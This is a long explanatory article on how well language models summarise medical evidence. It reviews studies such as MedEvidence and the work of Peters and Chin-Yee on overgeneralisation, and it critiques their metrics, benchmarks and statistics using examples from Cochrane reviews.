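DeYoung and colleagues also proposed a remedy in which the system writes five different drafts. RobotReviewer then classifies each draft and each trial by whether it reports a significant effect. The system picks a draft that matches the majority of the trials, and gives no answer if none does.

Choosing among drafts raised the F1 score of every system in the table, but GPT-4 improved only from 0.628 to 0.653 and gave no answer for 45% of the reviews. Writing more drafts might not have helped much, since even when the researchers used the true pooled result to choose, GPT-4 had no matching draft for 41% of reviews. The scores cover only the reviews a system answered, and the same program both chose the drafts and graded them. For the film summaries, two of the researchers compared pairs without knowing which method had produced which, and preferred the selected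 drafts. They reported no such check for the medical summaries.

A more basic problem is that the selection rule counts significant trials. Two trials like the Nepalese one would show a clear reduction in deaths when pooled, but the rule would choose a draft reporting no effect because neither trial is significant alone. A better rule would extract the numbers and run a meta-analysis, but then the difficult work would come before writing the summary.

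### Why counting shared words fails

Developers of these systems usually measured progress with ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words or phrases a generated summary shares with a human-written one. Suppose a review concludes:

- "There is evidence that chlorhexidine reduces deaths in newborns."

and a model writes:

- "There is no evidence that chlorhexidine reduces deaths in newborns."

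The model's sentence contains all nine words of the original plus one more. Its ROUGE-1 score, which counts matching single words, is 0.95 out of 1, and its ROUGE-2 score, which counts matching pairs of adjacent words, is 0.82. The sentence "Studies suggest antiseptic cord care saves babies' lives" is much closer in meaning but shares no words with the original, so it scores zero on both.

Training has a similar weakness. A summariser learns by predicting each next word of the human-written conclusion, and this procedure gives no extra weight to the words that convey the finding, such as a single "no" in a 75-word conclusion.

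Wallace and colleagues found no significant relationship between ROUGE scores and their doctor's ratings of factual accuracy. In tests by DeYoung and colleagues, GPT-4 and Flan-T5-XL had almost the same ROUGE-1 score (0.273 and 0.268), but their F1 scores for reporting the right result were 0.628 and 0.487.

Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) studied the problem more systematically in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*. They had two people with biomedical training assess about 100 summaries from each of six systems, most of them entries in a public competition to summarise Cochrane reviews. The annotators recorded whether each summary agreed with the review on the patients, treatment, outcome, direction of effect and strength of the claim. The correlation between ROUGE and agreement on direction was 0.007, where 0 means no relationship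 and 1 a perfect one. For BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words so synonyms can count as matches, it was 0.036. Even a measure designed to detect the direction of effect correlated only weakly with the human assessments.

These scores also ranked the systems badly. SciSpace came first on BERTScore and second on ROUGE, but last when five people chose between pairs of summaries. The system those people liked best came fifth on both scores. Their preferences were also unreliable, because their second choice was the worst of the six on direction. Only one of the five had biomedical training, and they may have found it easier to recognise a summary on the right topic in good English than one with the right result.

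Wang and colleagues also found that the systems had learned stock phrases. Some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries, far more often than in Cochrane's own. Most of the long repeated sequences came from the conclusions used in training, and almost none came from the trials being summarised. Some, such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use", state a finding. A system can therefore score points for matching Cochrane's wording, and sometimes give the right conclusion, with a sentence that isn't based on the trials.

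Grading with a language model seems to work better. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025), GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.55 with human ratings of factual accuracy when it could check the paper abstracts, while several automated measures designed to detect factual errors still agreed poorly with people. Later benchmarks also split summaries into atomic facts, which are statements a grader can check one at a time.

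### The first tests of general chatbots

By 2023, researchers could ask a general-purpose model for a summary without training it on Cochrane reviews. *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (Shaib, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3 on 100 single trials and 50 Cochrane reviews. The researchers chose trials published after the model's release so that none could have been in its training data. Three medically trained people assessed all the single-trial summaries, and three others assessed all the review summaries.

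GPT-3 summarised single trials well. The raters found most summaries coherent, useful and true to the key results. Omissions were more common than errors, and the most common was the number of patients, which was missing for 41 of the 100 trials. That number matters mainly to someone combining several trials, who needs to know which were large.

For the reviews, the researchers had GPT-3 summarise each trial abstract separately, then asked it what those summaries showed about the review's question. They needed two stages because the abstracts for about 41% of the reviews were too long for the model to process together. Raters judged that most of the final summaries followed from the trial summaries, but fewer than half of the final summaries agreed with Cochrane's conclusion. GPT-3 described most treatments as beneficial, while Cochrane's reviewers were more cautious.

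A Cochrane review of felbamate, an epilepsy drug, included three trials. Two abstracts called the drug effective and safe. The third reported no significant reduction in seizures but argued that the data still suggested a strong effect. GPT-3's summary called felbamate "an effective and safe add-on therapy". Cochrane's reviewers found "no reliable evidence" to support using it, citing the small number of trials, flaws in their methods and differences in what they measured. Giving GPT-3 five worked examples did not change its summary's conclusion.

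The raters judged GPT-3's single-trial and multi-trial summaries by different standards, so the results don't establish that it could read one trial but not combine several. They checked the single-trial summaries only against the trial's own abstract, so a summary that repeated an abstract's overstatement would have passed. They checked the multi-trial summaries against a review whose authors had read the full reports. In both tests GPT-3 stayed close to the text it received, often copying sentences almost word for word, and it had no access to the details that made Cochrane's reviewers doubt the felbamate trials. A later benchmark, MedEvidence, tests models on the same trials the reviewers used.

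Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, set an easier task. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 the abstracts of 53 Cochrane reviews, without the authors' conclusions, and asked for a four-sentence summary of each. (Their GPT-3.5 was the model that Shaib and colleagues called GPT-3.) Cochrane's reviewers had already found the trials, pooled the results and rated the certainty, so the model only had to summarise the findings. Six specialists each assessed the summaries in their own field.

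ChatGPT did best when it received only the review's objectives and main results. Fewer than 10% of those summaries contained a factual inconsistency, and fewer than 10% seemed likely to cause medical harm. With the rest of the abstract included, it made more errors and left out more of the important findings. The specialists' comments yielded three types of error:

| Type of error | What the review reported | What the summary claimed |
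|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation: wrong direction or certainty | Antipsychotics have a negligible effect on psychosis in dementia | They are effective |
| Fabrication: a finding with no basis in the source | Nothing about satisfaction or quality of life after exercise for neck pain | Exercise could improve both |
| Attribute error: a wrong, missing or invented detail | Two trials | Four trials |

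Misinterpretation and omission caused most of the potential harm. Misinterpretation included both overstating and understating the certainty of evidence. For example, one summary expressed low confidence in a finding that a procedure for narrowed brain arteries raises the short-term risk of stroke and death, although Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate-certainty. A reader might therefore underestimate the risk.

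The specialists also assessed Cochrane's own conclusions, mixed in random order with the generated summaries, and marked 28% of Cochrane's as containing fabrications. They could check only against the abstracts, so the full reviews probably supported some of the statements they marked. Tang and colleagues confirmed this in at least one case, where the abstract omitted the severity of the patients' artery disease but the full review reported it.

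## MedEvidence: giving models the same trials the reviewers had

GPT-3 reached a different conclusion from Cochrane about felbamate, but it had been given only short abstracts, while the reviewers had read the full reports. Polzak and colleagues built the MedEvidence benchmark to make the comparison fairer. It gives a model a question that a Cochrane review has answered, along with the studies the reviewers based their answer on, and checks whether the model reaches the same conclusion. The model doesn't have to find trials or write a summary, so wrong answers should mostly come from errors in reading or combining the evidence.

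One question about the cord-care trials is whether neonatal mortality is higher, lower or the same with chlorhexidine compared with dry cord care. DeepSeek V3, the model with the best overall score, quoted the risk ratios from Bangladesh, Nepal and Pakistan correctly and answered "lower", as Cochrane had. It got no credit, apparently because it put the word in bold and the asterisks prevented the exact match that the scoring program required. Its explanation also left out the disappointing daily-cleansing arm in Bangladesh, an omission the program could not detect.

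### Turning reviews into questions

Three annotators, each with one to five years of graduate education, read the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2014 to April 2024 and turned individual findings into questions. They ended up with 284 questions from 100 reviews. Every question has one of five answers:

| Answer | What the reviewers had concluded |
|---|---|
| Higher, or lower | There is a difference, stated firmly ("increases") or with a hedge ("may reduce") |
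| No difference | There is "no difference" or "no significant difference" |
| Uncertain effect | They analysed the data but were too uncertain to judge the effect |
| Insufficient data | No study had enough data to analyse |

The annotators discarded findings where the reviewers reported a difference but were very uncertain about it. Since "reduces" and "may reduce" both become "lower", MedEvidence can't detect when a model drops the "may".

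A question also had to be answerable from the material supplied. The annotators looked up each study's weight in the review's meta-analysis and kept the question only if usable studies carried at least 75% of the total. A study was usable if it gave numbers for both groups and a statistic for the difference between them, such as a risk ratio or a p-value. Using the weights calculated earlier for the cord-care trials, the annotators would keep the question without the Nepalese report, since 77% of the weight would remain, but would have to drop it without the Bangladeshi report, which would leave 45%.

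The questions draw on 329 studies, of which Polzak and colleagues could supply the full text of 114 and only the abstract of the other 215. An abstract can easily meet the 75% rule but omit details that reviewers need to judge risk of bias, such as how many patients dropped out. The benchmark also covers only reviews with 12 or fewer studies, all with abstracts in PubMed, so it leaves out larger reviews and those that relied on unpublished trials.

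### The scores, and 34 missing questions

Polzak and colleagues tested 25 models released up to 2025. DeepSeek V3 answered 62.4% of the questions correctly (95% CI 56.4 to 68.5) and GPT-4.1 answered 60.4% correctly (54.3 to 66.5). These scores are too close to say which model was better.

No whole number of correct answers out of 284 gives 62.4% or 60.4%, but 156 and 151 out of 250 do. The scores for different types of source material also fit a total of 250, with 130 questions using abstracts only, 63 using full texts only and 57 using a mixture. The paper doesn't explain the difference of 34 questions. Scores from a later experiment, in which the models first saw up to three worked examples, fit 247 questions. The researchers probably left the examples out of the scoring there, but that can't explain the other 34. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on all 284 questions would be 67% if it had got those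 34 right and 55% if it had got them wrong.

| Model | All 250 questions | Abstracts only | Full texts only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 62.4% | 63.8% | 46.0% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4% | 61.5% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.8% | 60.0% | 52.4% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.8% | 60.0% | 38.1% | 61.4% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | 32.8% | 60.0% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

The models used the studies they were given and weren't simply remembering Cochrane's answers. When Polzak and colleagues withheld the studies, DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell to 32.4%, and that of GPT-4.1 mini, the best of the five models tested this way, fell from 56.4% to 42.8%. Random guessing among five answers would give 20%, about half of GPT-4.1 mini's score, so some general medical knowledge, or a sense of which answers are common, probably contributes.

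Larger models and models that reason more were not reliably more accurate. Accuracy rose with model size up to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and then levelled off. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, did slightly worse than DeepSeek V3, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Medical fine-tuning, or further training of a general model on medical material, didn't help overall and often seemed to do harm. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical version of Llama 3.1 70B, scored 22 points lower than the original. But on the questions with abstracts only, the two scored the same, and the smaller HuatuoGPT beat its general counterpart, 38.5% to 26.9%. The medical models had trouble mainly with long documents and the answer format. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B could take in 16,000 tokens at a time in these tests, against Llama's 131,000, and each of the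 four medical models gave valid answers to fewer than 60% of the questions. OpenBioLLM 8B never gave a valid answer and scored zero, although it had correctly explained, for example, that the hormone ghrelin increases food intake in cancer patients. The results are a good reason not to choose these particular models, but weak evidence that medical training makes a model's judgement worse.

The effect of full text also depended on the model. DeepSeek R1 scored 4.8 points higher with full articles, where available, than with abstracts alone, while HuatuoGPT-o1-70B scored 24.8 points higher with abstracts alone. Most models scored lowest on questions whose sources were all full texts, which Polzak and colleagues take as a sign that long documents are hard to use. Document length can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3 scored highest on questions that mixed full texts with abstracts.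 The groups also contain different questions, and a question based on a single study cannot be in the mixed group.

### What better instructions changed

Worked examples helped four of the five models that received them. Llama 4 Maverick had often failed to give a valid answer, but with three examples its score rose from 44.8% to 63.2%, slightly above DeepSeek V3's original score. Llama 3.3 70B gained almost 9 points even though its answers had always been in the right format, so the examples must have done more than teach it. The fifth model, DeepSeek V3, dropped to 57.5%.

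Polzak and colleagues also wrote an expert-guided prompt. In it, they told the model to act as the author of a Cochrane review, summarise each study's design, population and findings, and grade its level of evidence. The model then answered the question from its own summaries. The prompt raised the accuracy of the five weakest models but lowered DeepSeek V3's by nearly 20 points, and accuracy still depended on how certain the evidence was.

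The prompt that told the model to be critical also made it answer from summaries instead of the studies, and a summary may omit the one number that matters. The results therefore don't establish that telling a model to be critical doesn't work. The grading scale mostly ranks types of study, with reviews and randomised trials at the top and expert opinion at the bottom, so it is little help in weighing a handful of randomised trials with different flaws. Neither prompt explained how "uncertain effect" differs from "no difference" or "insufficient data", although the annotators had written rules for this.

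Shuffling the order of the studies made little difference to accuracy. All five models tested lost between 1 and 5 points, which Polzak and colleagues attribute to chance. DeYoung and colleagues had examined whether a system gives the same answer to the same question when the order changes. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this, because a model could change many individual answers and still get the same number right.

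### Three clinicians and twenty questions

For a human comparison, Polzak and colleagues recruited three clinicians with an average of four years' experience. Each answered 20 randomly selected questions using the same material the models received, taking about ten minutes per question. They averaged 71.7%, with scores ranging from 65% to 75%, so they got 13, 15 and 15 questions right.

This is the basis for the claim that models still lag behind experts, but it is weak evidence. A clinician who gets 15 out of 20 questions right could have a true accuracy of about 53% to 89%. Pooling all 60 answers narrows the range to 59% to 81%, but that treats them as answers to 60 separate questions. There were probably only 20, because the researchers also report how well the clinicians agreed, which requires them to have answered the same questions. DeepSeek V3's 62.4% is within both ranges. The researchers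 compare the clinicians' scores with the models' scores on the whole benchmark, using the best clinician's 75% as the mark to beat. A fairer comparison would use the models' scores on the same 20 questions.

Agreement among the three doctors was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So they often chose different answers after reading the same pages.

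For each of the 20 questions, at least one clinician chose the correct answer, whereas the full benchmark has 53 questions that no model answered correctly. A random sample of 20 would include about four of those 53 on average, so the clinicians probably solved some that no model could. Luck would account for part of this, since if three people guess among five answers, there is about an even chance that at least one is right.

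### When the trials disagree

Polzak and colleagues tested whether models do worse when the individual studies don't support the review's conclusion. They had DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time and counted how many of the studies led it to the review's answer. When given all the studies together, DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time if every study had individually led it to that answer, and 41% of the time if none had. Other models showed the same trend.

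The difference is large, but part of it is circular. If DeepSeek V3 misreads the only study for a question, that study is labeled as disagreeing with the review, and DeepSeek V3 will probably misread it again when it gets the same question and study in the main test. Polzak and colleagues checked the labels by having two of the clinicians answer 50 questions each from a single study, and the clinicians' results matched the model's labels 74% of the time. About a quarter of the labels are therefore open to dispute, though the clinicians will have made errors too.

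Individual cases give better evidence that models are weak at combining trials. A Cochrane review of CPR by untrained bystanders compared continuous chest compressions with compressions paused for rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference in survival, and a model answered "no difference". But pooling the trials gave a risk ratio of 1.21 (1.01 to 1.46) in favour of continuous compressions. The model had counted significant results, a shortcut that would also fail with two copies of the Nepalese cord-care trial.

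DeepSeek R1 did something similar with two trials of donepezil, a dementia drug, in people with multiple sclerosis. Clinicians' impressions of the patients' thinking favoured the drug in both trials, with p-values of 0.036 and 0.097, and Cochrane's pooled result was significant. But DeepSeek R1 called the two trials' results conflicting and answered "uncertain effect". Only 13 of 24 models answered correctly.

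### The methylphenidate trial

All the models failed a question about whether methylphenidate, a stimulant, relieves fatigue in Parkinson's disease better than placebo. Cochrane's answer, based on one small trial, was "no difference". DeepSeek V3's answer was "lower", meaning less fatigue with the drug. This repeated the investigators' report that fatigue scores fell significantly in the methylphenidate group but not in the placebo group.

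This doesn't show that the drug works, because the investigators compared each group with its own starting point instead of comparing the drug group with the placebo group. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other don't show that the groups differ.

For example, suppose fatigue scores fall by 8 points with the drug and 5 points with placebo, each with a standard error of 3.5. The fall is significant with the drug (p = 0.02) but not with placebo (p = 0.15). The difference between the two falls is only 3 points, and its standard error is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 4.9. That gives a p-value of about 0.5, so the trial would provide almost no evidence that the drug beats placebo.

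Cochrane's reviewers compared the groups and found no significant difference. A critical reader should have noticed that the trial's abstract lacked this comparison, but none of the models' answers reflected this. Even so, a reader could not have concluded "no difference" from the abstract alone. According to Polzak and colleagues, it mentions a smaller improvement with placebo but gives no numbers for it, and the difference can't be calculated without them. A careful person working from the abstract would have answered "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data", and the scoring program would have marked either answer wrong too. The question also seems to break the benchmark's own rule that a usable study must include a statistic for the difference between groups.

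### "No difference" and "uncertain effect"

Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". Even the better ones rarely chose "uncertain effect", and they often confused it with "no difference". The distinction matters to patients, because "no difference" means that researchers found the treatments performed about equally well, while "uncertain effect" means that nobody knows how they compare.

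Another question that every model got wrong comes from a trial in schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. Pupils and staff who had been in contact with a case either took daily tests and kept attending, or isolated at home for ten days. The question was whether the rate of any PCR-confirmed infection differed between the two policies. Cochrane's reviewers were uncertain because PCR data were available for only 76% of isolation schools and 83% of daily-testing schools, and because the confidence interval was wide and included the possibility of no effect.

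DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". It cited an adjusted rate ratio of 0.96 (0.75 to 1.22), but this was for infections with symptoms, and the question was about all infections. Even for symptomatic infections, the interval runs from 25% fewer cases with daily testing to 22% more. A school might reasonably accept that range, and the investigators had designed the trial to show that daily testing was not much worse than isolation, but the result doesn't show that the policies are equivalent. The model had the full article, so it could have found the missing data.

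This looks like a plain failure of judgement, except that the benchmark rewards the same reasoning elsewhere. The annotators' rules turn "no significant difference" into "no difference", so the correct label depends on how the reviewers described a non-significant result:

| Question | Results in the trials | Cochrane's answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does closing a small hole in the heart prevent strokes better than drugs? | p = 0.37, 0.34 and 0.08 | No difference | Uncertain effect (DeepSeek V3) |
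| Do two ways of giving fluids during surgery lead to different rates of major complications? | p = 0.27, 0.62, 0.36 and 1.00 | Uncertain effect | No difference (GPT-4.1) |

The reviewers had reasons for treating these differently. In the surgery review, they cited flaws in the studies, imprecise results and trials that didn't quite fit the question. GPT-4.1 mentioned none of these problems, and 23 of 24 models gave a wrong answer. But no one could tell from p-values alone which label to choose, and the models had no definitions of the labels.

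The heart question concerns a patent foramen ovale, an opening between the upper chambers that normally closes after birth and can let a clot pass through to the brain. DeepSeek V3 chose "uncertain effect" because one of the three trials, RESPECT, showed a benefit when the investigators counted only patients who had followed the protocol or received the treatment. Polzak and colleagues rightly criticise this, because reviewers normally analyse patients in the groups to which they were randomly assigned. When DeepSeek V3 received each trial separately, it gave Cochrane's answer all three times.

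In 2017, however, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two new trials, CLOSE and REDUCE, and a longer follow-up of RESPECT. All three found fewer strokes after closure in patients aged 60 or under whose earlier stroke had no other apparent cause. Cochrane's 2015 answer was a fair reading of the trials available then, and the question still works as a test of agreement with that review. But "no difference" is now out of date as a guide to treating these patients, and "uncertain effect" would have been safer to tell a doctor in 2015.

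### How much the results show about scepticism

Polzak and colleagues conclude that all the models lack scientific scepticism towards weak findings, noting that accuracy rises with the certainty of the evidence. Much of that rise could come from the answer categories, because questions with the answer "uncertain effect" nearly always rest on very uncertain evidence, and models are bad at choosing that answer. Also, a model given only an abstract can't account for missing data that the abstract doesn't report, and abstracts sometimes contain spin.

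The more convincing evidence comes from questions where the trial's weakness was visible. A trial of doxepin, an antidepressant, reported less fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease (p = 0.02), but Cochrane's reviewers dismissed the result because the trial had only 12 patients. DeepSeek R1 answered "lower" without mentioning the trial's size, and none of the 24 models gave the correct answer. DeepSeek V3 did better on a trial of feeding methods in 87 newborns, where two babies in one group and none in the other developed a dangerous bowel disease. It was the only model to note that the numbers were too small for a conclusion and answer "uncertain effect", which suggests that models can make this judgment, but not reliably.

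*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) also supports the charge. It had models write conclusions for 81 meta-analyses and found that every model tested accepted factually incorrect evidence and turned it into a coherent but false conclusion. Failing to reject false evidence isn't quite the same as failing to discount a small trial, but in both cases the model relies on whatever evidence it receives. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) found that the strength of the evidence could be recovered from the models' internal activity, but not from the grades they gave. This suggests that a model may carry information about how weak a finding is without using it in the answer.

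Nobody seems to have published MedEvidence scores for models newer than those in the paper, so 62% is a poor guide to what current models would achieve. Med Evidence Bench, introduced in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), has a similar name but is a separate test with Chinese-language clinical scenarios. Its ten models averaged 0.770 out of 1 for identifying the relevant facts about a realistic case and 0.165 for matching them to evidence. Agents that had to find the evidence themselves also did poorly on Cochrane's conclusions, with a best score of 0.337 out of 1 in Princeton CITP's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*

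A rerun of MedEvidence with current models would be more informative if the prompt defined the five answers and half of the attempts included the reviewers' risk-of-bias tables. If the tables sharply raised accuracy on the "uncertain effect" questions, the earlier models' main problem would have been missing information. Otherwise, the charge that models lack scepticism would be much harder to dispute.

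## Summaries that overgeneralise or repeat spin

MedEvidence can't detect when a summary drops the word "may", but other researchers have tested wording directly. Some compared the breadth of claims in summaries and their sources. Others gave models abstracts that exaggerated a trial's results or were false, and recorded how the models interpreted them.

### Three ways to broaden a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts and 600 were summaries of full articles. The researchers looked for three markers of a broad claim, which a result from the Bangladeshi cord-care trial can illustrate:

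| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Trial result | Among newborns in Bangladesh, a single cord cleansing with chlorhexidine reduced deaths within 28 days. |
| Studied group dropped | Chlorhexidine cord cleansing reduces newborn deaths. |
| Past tense turned to present | Among newborns in Bangladesh, a single cord cleansing with chlorhexidine reduces deaths within 28 days. |
| Finding turned into advice | Health workers should cleanse newborns' cords with chlorhexidine. |

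Linguists call the second sentence a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most". A doctor in a hospital maternity ward might think the sentence applied there, although most of the babies in the cord trials were born at home. The advice in the last row goes further than WHO's, which recommends chlorhexidine only where families commonly put harmful substances on the stump. Changing only the tense misleads readers least, because the sentence still gives the country, the treatment and the period.

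Peters and Chin-Yee classified a text as "generalised" if its statements of results contained at least one of these markers, and as "restricted" otherwise. They counted an overgeneralisation when the source was restricted and its summary was generalised. They didn't judge whether the broader claim was true.

### How often models did it

The clearest figures come from 100 abstracts in the *Lancet*, *NEJM*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*. Only 20 abstracts contained a generalised claim. The table shows how many summaries out of 100 contained one. The researchers requested summaries in three ways: with a plain request, with an instruction to work step by step, and with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

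| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

In the paper's headline result, which subtracts the 20 abstracts that were already generalised, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases.

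Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising research because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced twice as many generalised texts as the journals did. Its p-value (0.064) is close to ChatGPT-4.5's (0.047), which the paper lists as significant, and neither meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers set for this analysis. The evidence that newer models are worse is mixed, since Llama and Claude became more prone to broad claims with each version tested but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o.

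Some of the paper's comparisons sound larger than they are because they are odds ratios. Llama 3.3's summaries contained a generalised claim about four and a half times as often as the abstracts did (89 out of 100 texts compared with 20 out of 100), but the paper describes them as 39 times more likely to contain one. Odds are the number of texts with such a claim divided by the number without, which gives 8.1 for the summaries and 0.25 for the abstracts. The ratio between those is 32, and the paper's statistical adjustments raise it to 39.

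Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 full medical articles that clinicians had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised claim were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries than in the clinicians' (95% CI 3.06 to 7.70). If 40% of the clinicians' summaries had contained one, for example, about 76% of the models' summaries would have, or not quite twice as many. The clinicians' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles themselves. The comparison included no Claude model, so the figure doesn't describe language models in general.

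Across the models, the instruction not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised claim (odds ratio 1.90, 1.11 to 3.26), although it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this is like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. A simpler one may be that the instruction didn't specify what kind of inaccuracy to avoid, and few people would think of verb tense. The instruction could also have led models to write more, or to add a closing sentence on what the study means, which would raise the count because a single broad claim is enough for a summary to be counted as generalised.

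Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, worked better. At a temperature of zero, the odds of a generalised claim were 76% lower than at 0.7. Most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change this setting. The researchers also propose that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. This would certainly improve the score, but whether it would make the summaries less misleading depends on what the score measures.

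### Whether the score measures misleading wording

The overgeneralisation score mostly measures tense. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries under every prompt equals the number that moved from past to present tense. This follows from the definitions. Generic claims and nearly all advice are in the present tense, so a summary can hardly add either without adding a present-tense claim.

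The coding therefore counts some harmless changes as overgeneralisations and misses some harmful ones. One study found that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats. ChatGPT-3.5's summary said it "does not significantly increase" them, which counts as an overgeneralisation. "Chlorhexidine reduced newborn deaths" would not count, although it omits the country, the single cleansing and the 28-day period.

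Other examples in the paper are more serious. One trial found that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but didn't affect their body mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary omits the doses, the duration, the comparison with placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it adds a claim about safety. The coffee and dulaglutide summaries count equally towards the total.

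Models rarely turned findings into advice, the change most likely to affect treatment directly. The older models did this in 0.5% to 5% of summaries. When given a plain request, all four removed recommendations slightly more often than they added them.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects to using abstracts from elite medical journals as the baseline, because they are among the most cautious texts scientists write and the same investigators usually interpret their results more freely in the discussion section. Readers also expect a summary to explain what a finding means. Grawitch concludes that the study detects departures from the wording of abstracts without separating exaggeration from reasonable inference. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that many broad claims are justified, but argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get one that stays within the text. The *Journal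 Watch* result supports them, because its clinicians also wrote short, useful summaries and seldom broadened the claims. This support is weaker if the digest simply follows the journals' habit of reporting results in the past tense.

Readers think a finding applies slightly less widely when it is stated in the past tense. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) asked 432 people to rate one-sentence research conclusions on five-point scales. Some saw a conclusion as a generic, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", some saw it in the past tense, and some saw it with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". The researchers also put the questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Across the people and models together, the past tense lowered ratings of how widely a finding applied by 0.36 points compared with the generic,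 and hedging lowered them by 0.30. Biomedical researchers reacted to the past tense more than laypeople did, so tense may matter more in a summary for clinicians than in one for patients.

The two chatbots rated generic statements as more widely applicable than laypeople did, and as considerably more credible (by 1.05 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek). When asked how best to report a significant result with a medium-sized effect, 6% of people chose "XYZ is an effective treatment", and 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged version 52% of the time. DeepSeek usually chose the same wording as people did, so not all language models favour the unhedged version.

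A better test for clinical use would check whether a summary accurately reports the patients, dose, comparison and duration. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025) tests one of these details, the patients' age. It measures whether three models' summaries of studies in children, adults and older people keep, omit or invent age information, and finds that their reliability varies with the age group.

### Evidence from newer models

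Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on the models available in 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models did not reliably produce the broad claims. He presents this as an anecdote, and a single article can't establish a rate.

Stronger evidence that current models still overstate research comes from outside medicine. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested whether six frontier systems could tell that earlier work had not answered 40 research questions, all taken from newly accepted papers and still open. When asked to judge, GPT-6 Astra correctly called 98% of the questions unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Its ordinary answers made related papers seem to establish more than they did. For all six systems, the gap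 between how often they judged a question unstudied and how often they plainly said so was 30 to 90 percentage points. In a wider comparison of 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately and had larger gaps.

The models identified most of their overstatements when Zyskind had them check the cited papers' full texts as a separate task. Building the answer from these checks raised Astra's rate of plain statements from 8% to 95%. If the same holds for clinical summaries, a second pass that compares each claim with the trial report should help more than an instruction to be accurate, but this still needs testing on trials.

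### Trial abstracts with and without spin

A summary can be faithful to its source and still mislead if the source contains spin. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, cite an estimate that about 60% of abstracts contain spin when the trial's main result is not significant. To measure the effect of spin on models, they used 30 pairs of abstracts that Boutron and colleagues had prepared for a 2014 study of clinicians and cancer researchers. Each pair describes one cancer trial whose main result was not significant. One version is the published abstract, which contains spin, and the other is a rewrite by Boutron's team that removes it. Both versions call the drugs "treatment A" and "comparator B" so that readers could not rely on what they already knew about them. The two versions differ in length by no more than 25 words.

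One pair of abstracts describes a trial in advanced breast cancer. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the disease progressed in the two groups, was 0.92 (0.74 to 1.14), so progression could have been anywhere from 26% slower to 14% faster with treatment A. The published abstract concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparator, with results "slightly favoring" treatment A. The rewritten abstract concludes that treatment A "was not more effective".

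Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely treatment A was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. The difference was 0.71 points for the clinicians and researchers in the 2014 study, and all 22 models were more affected than these experts.

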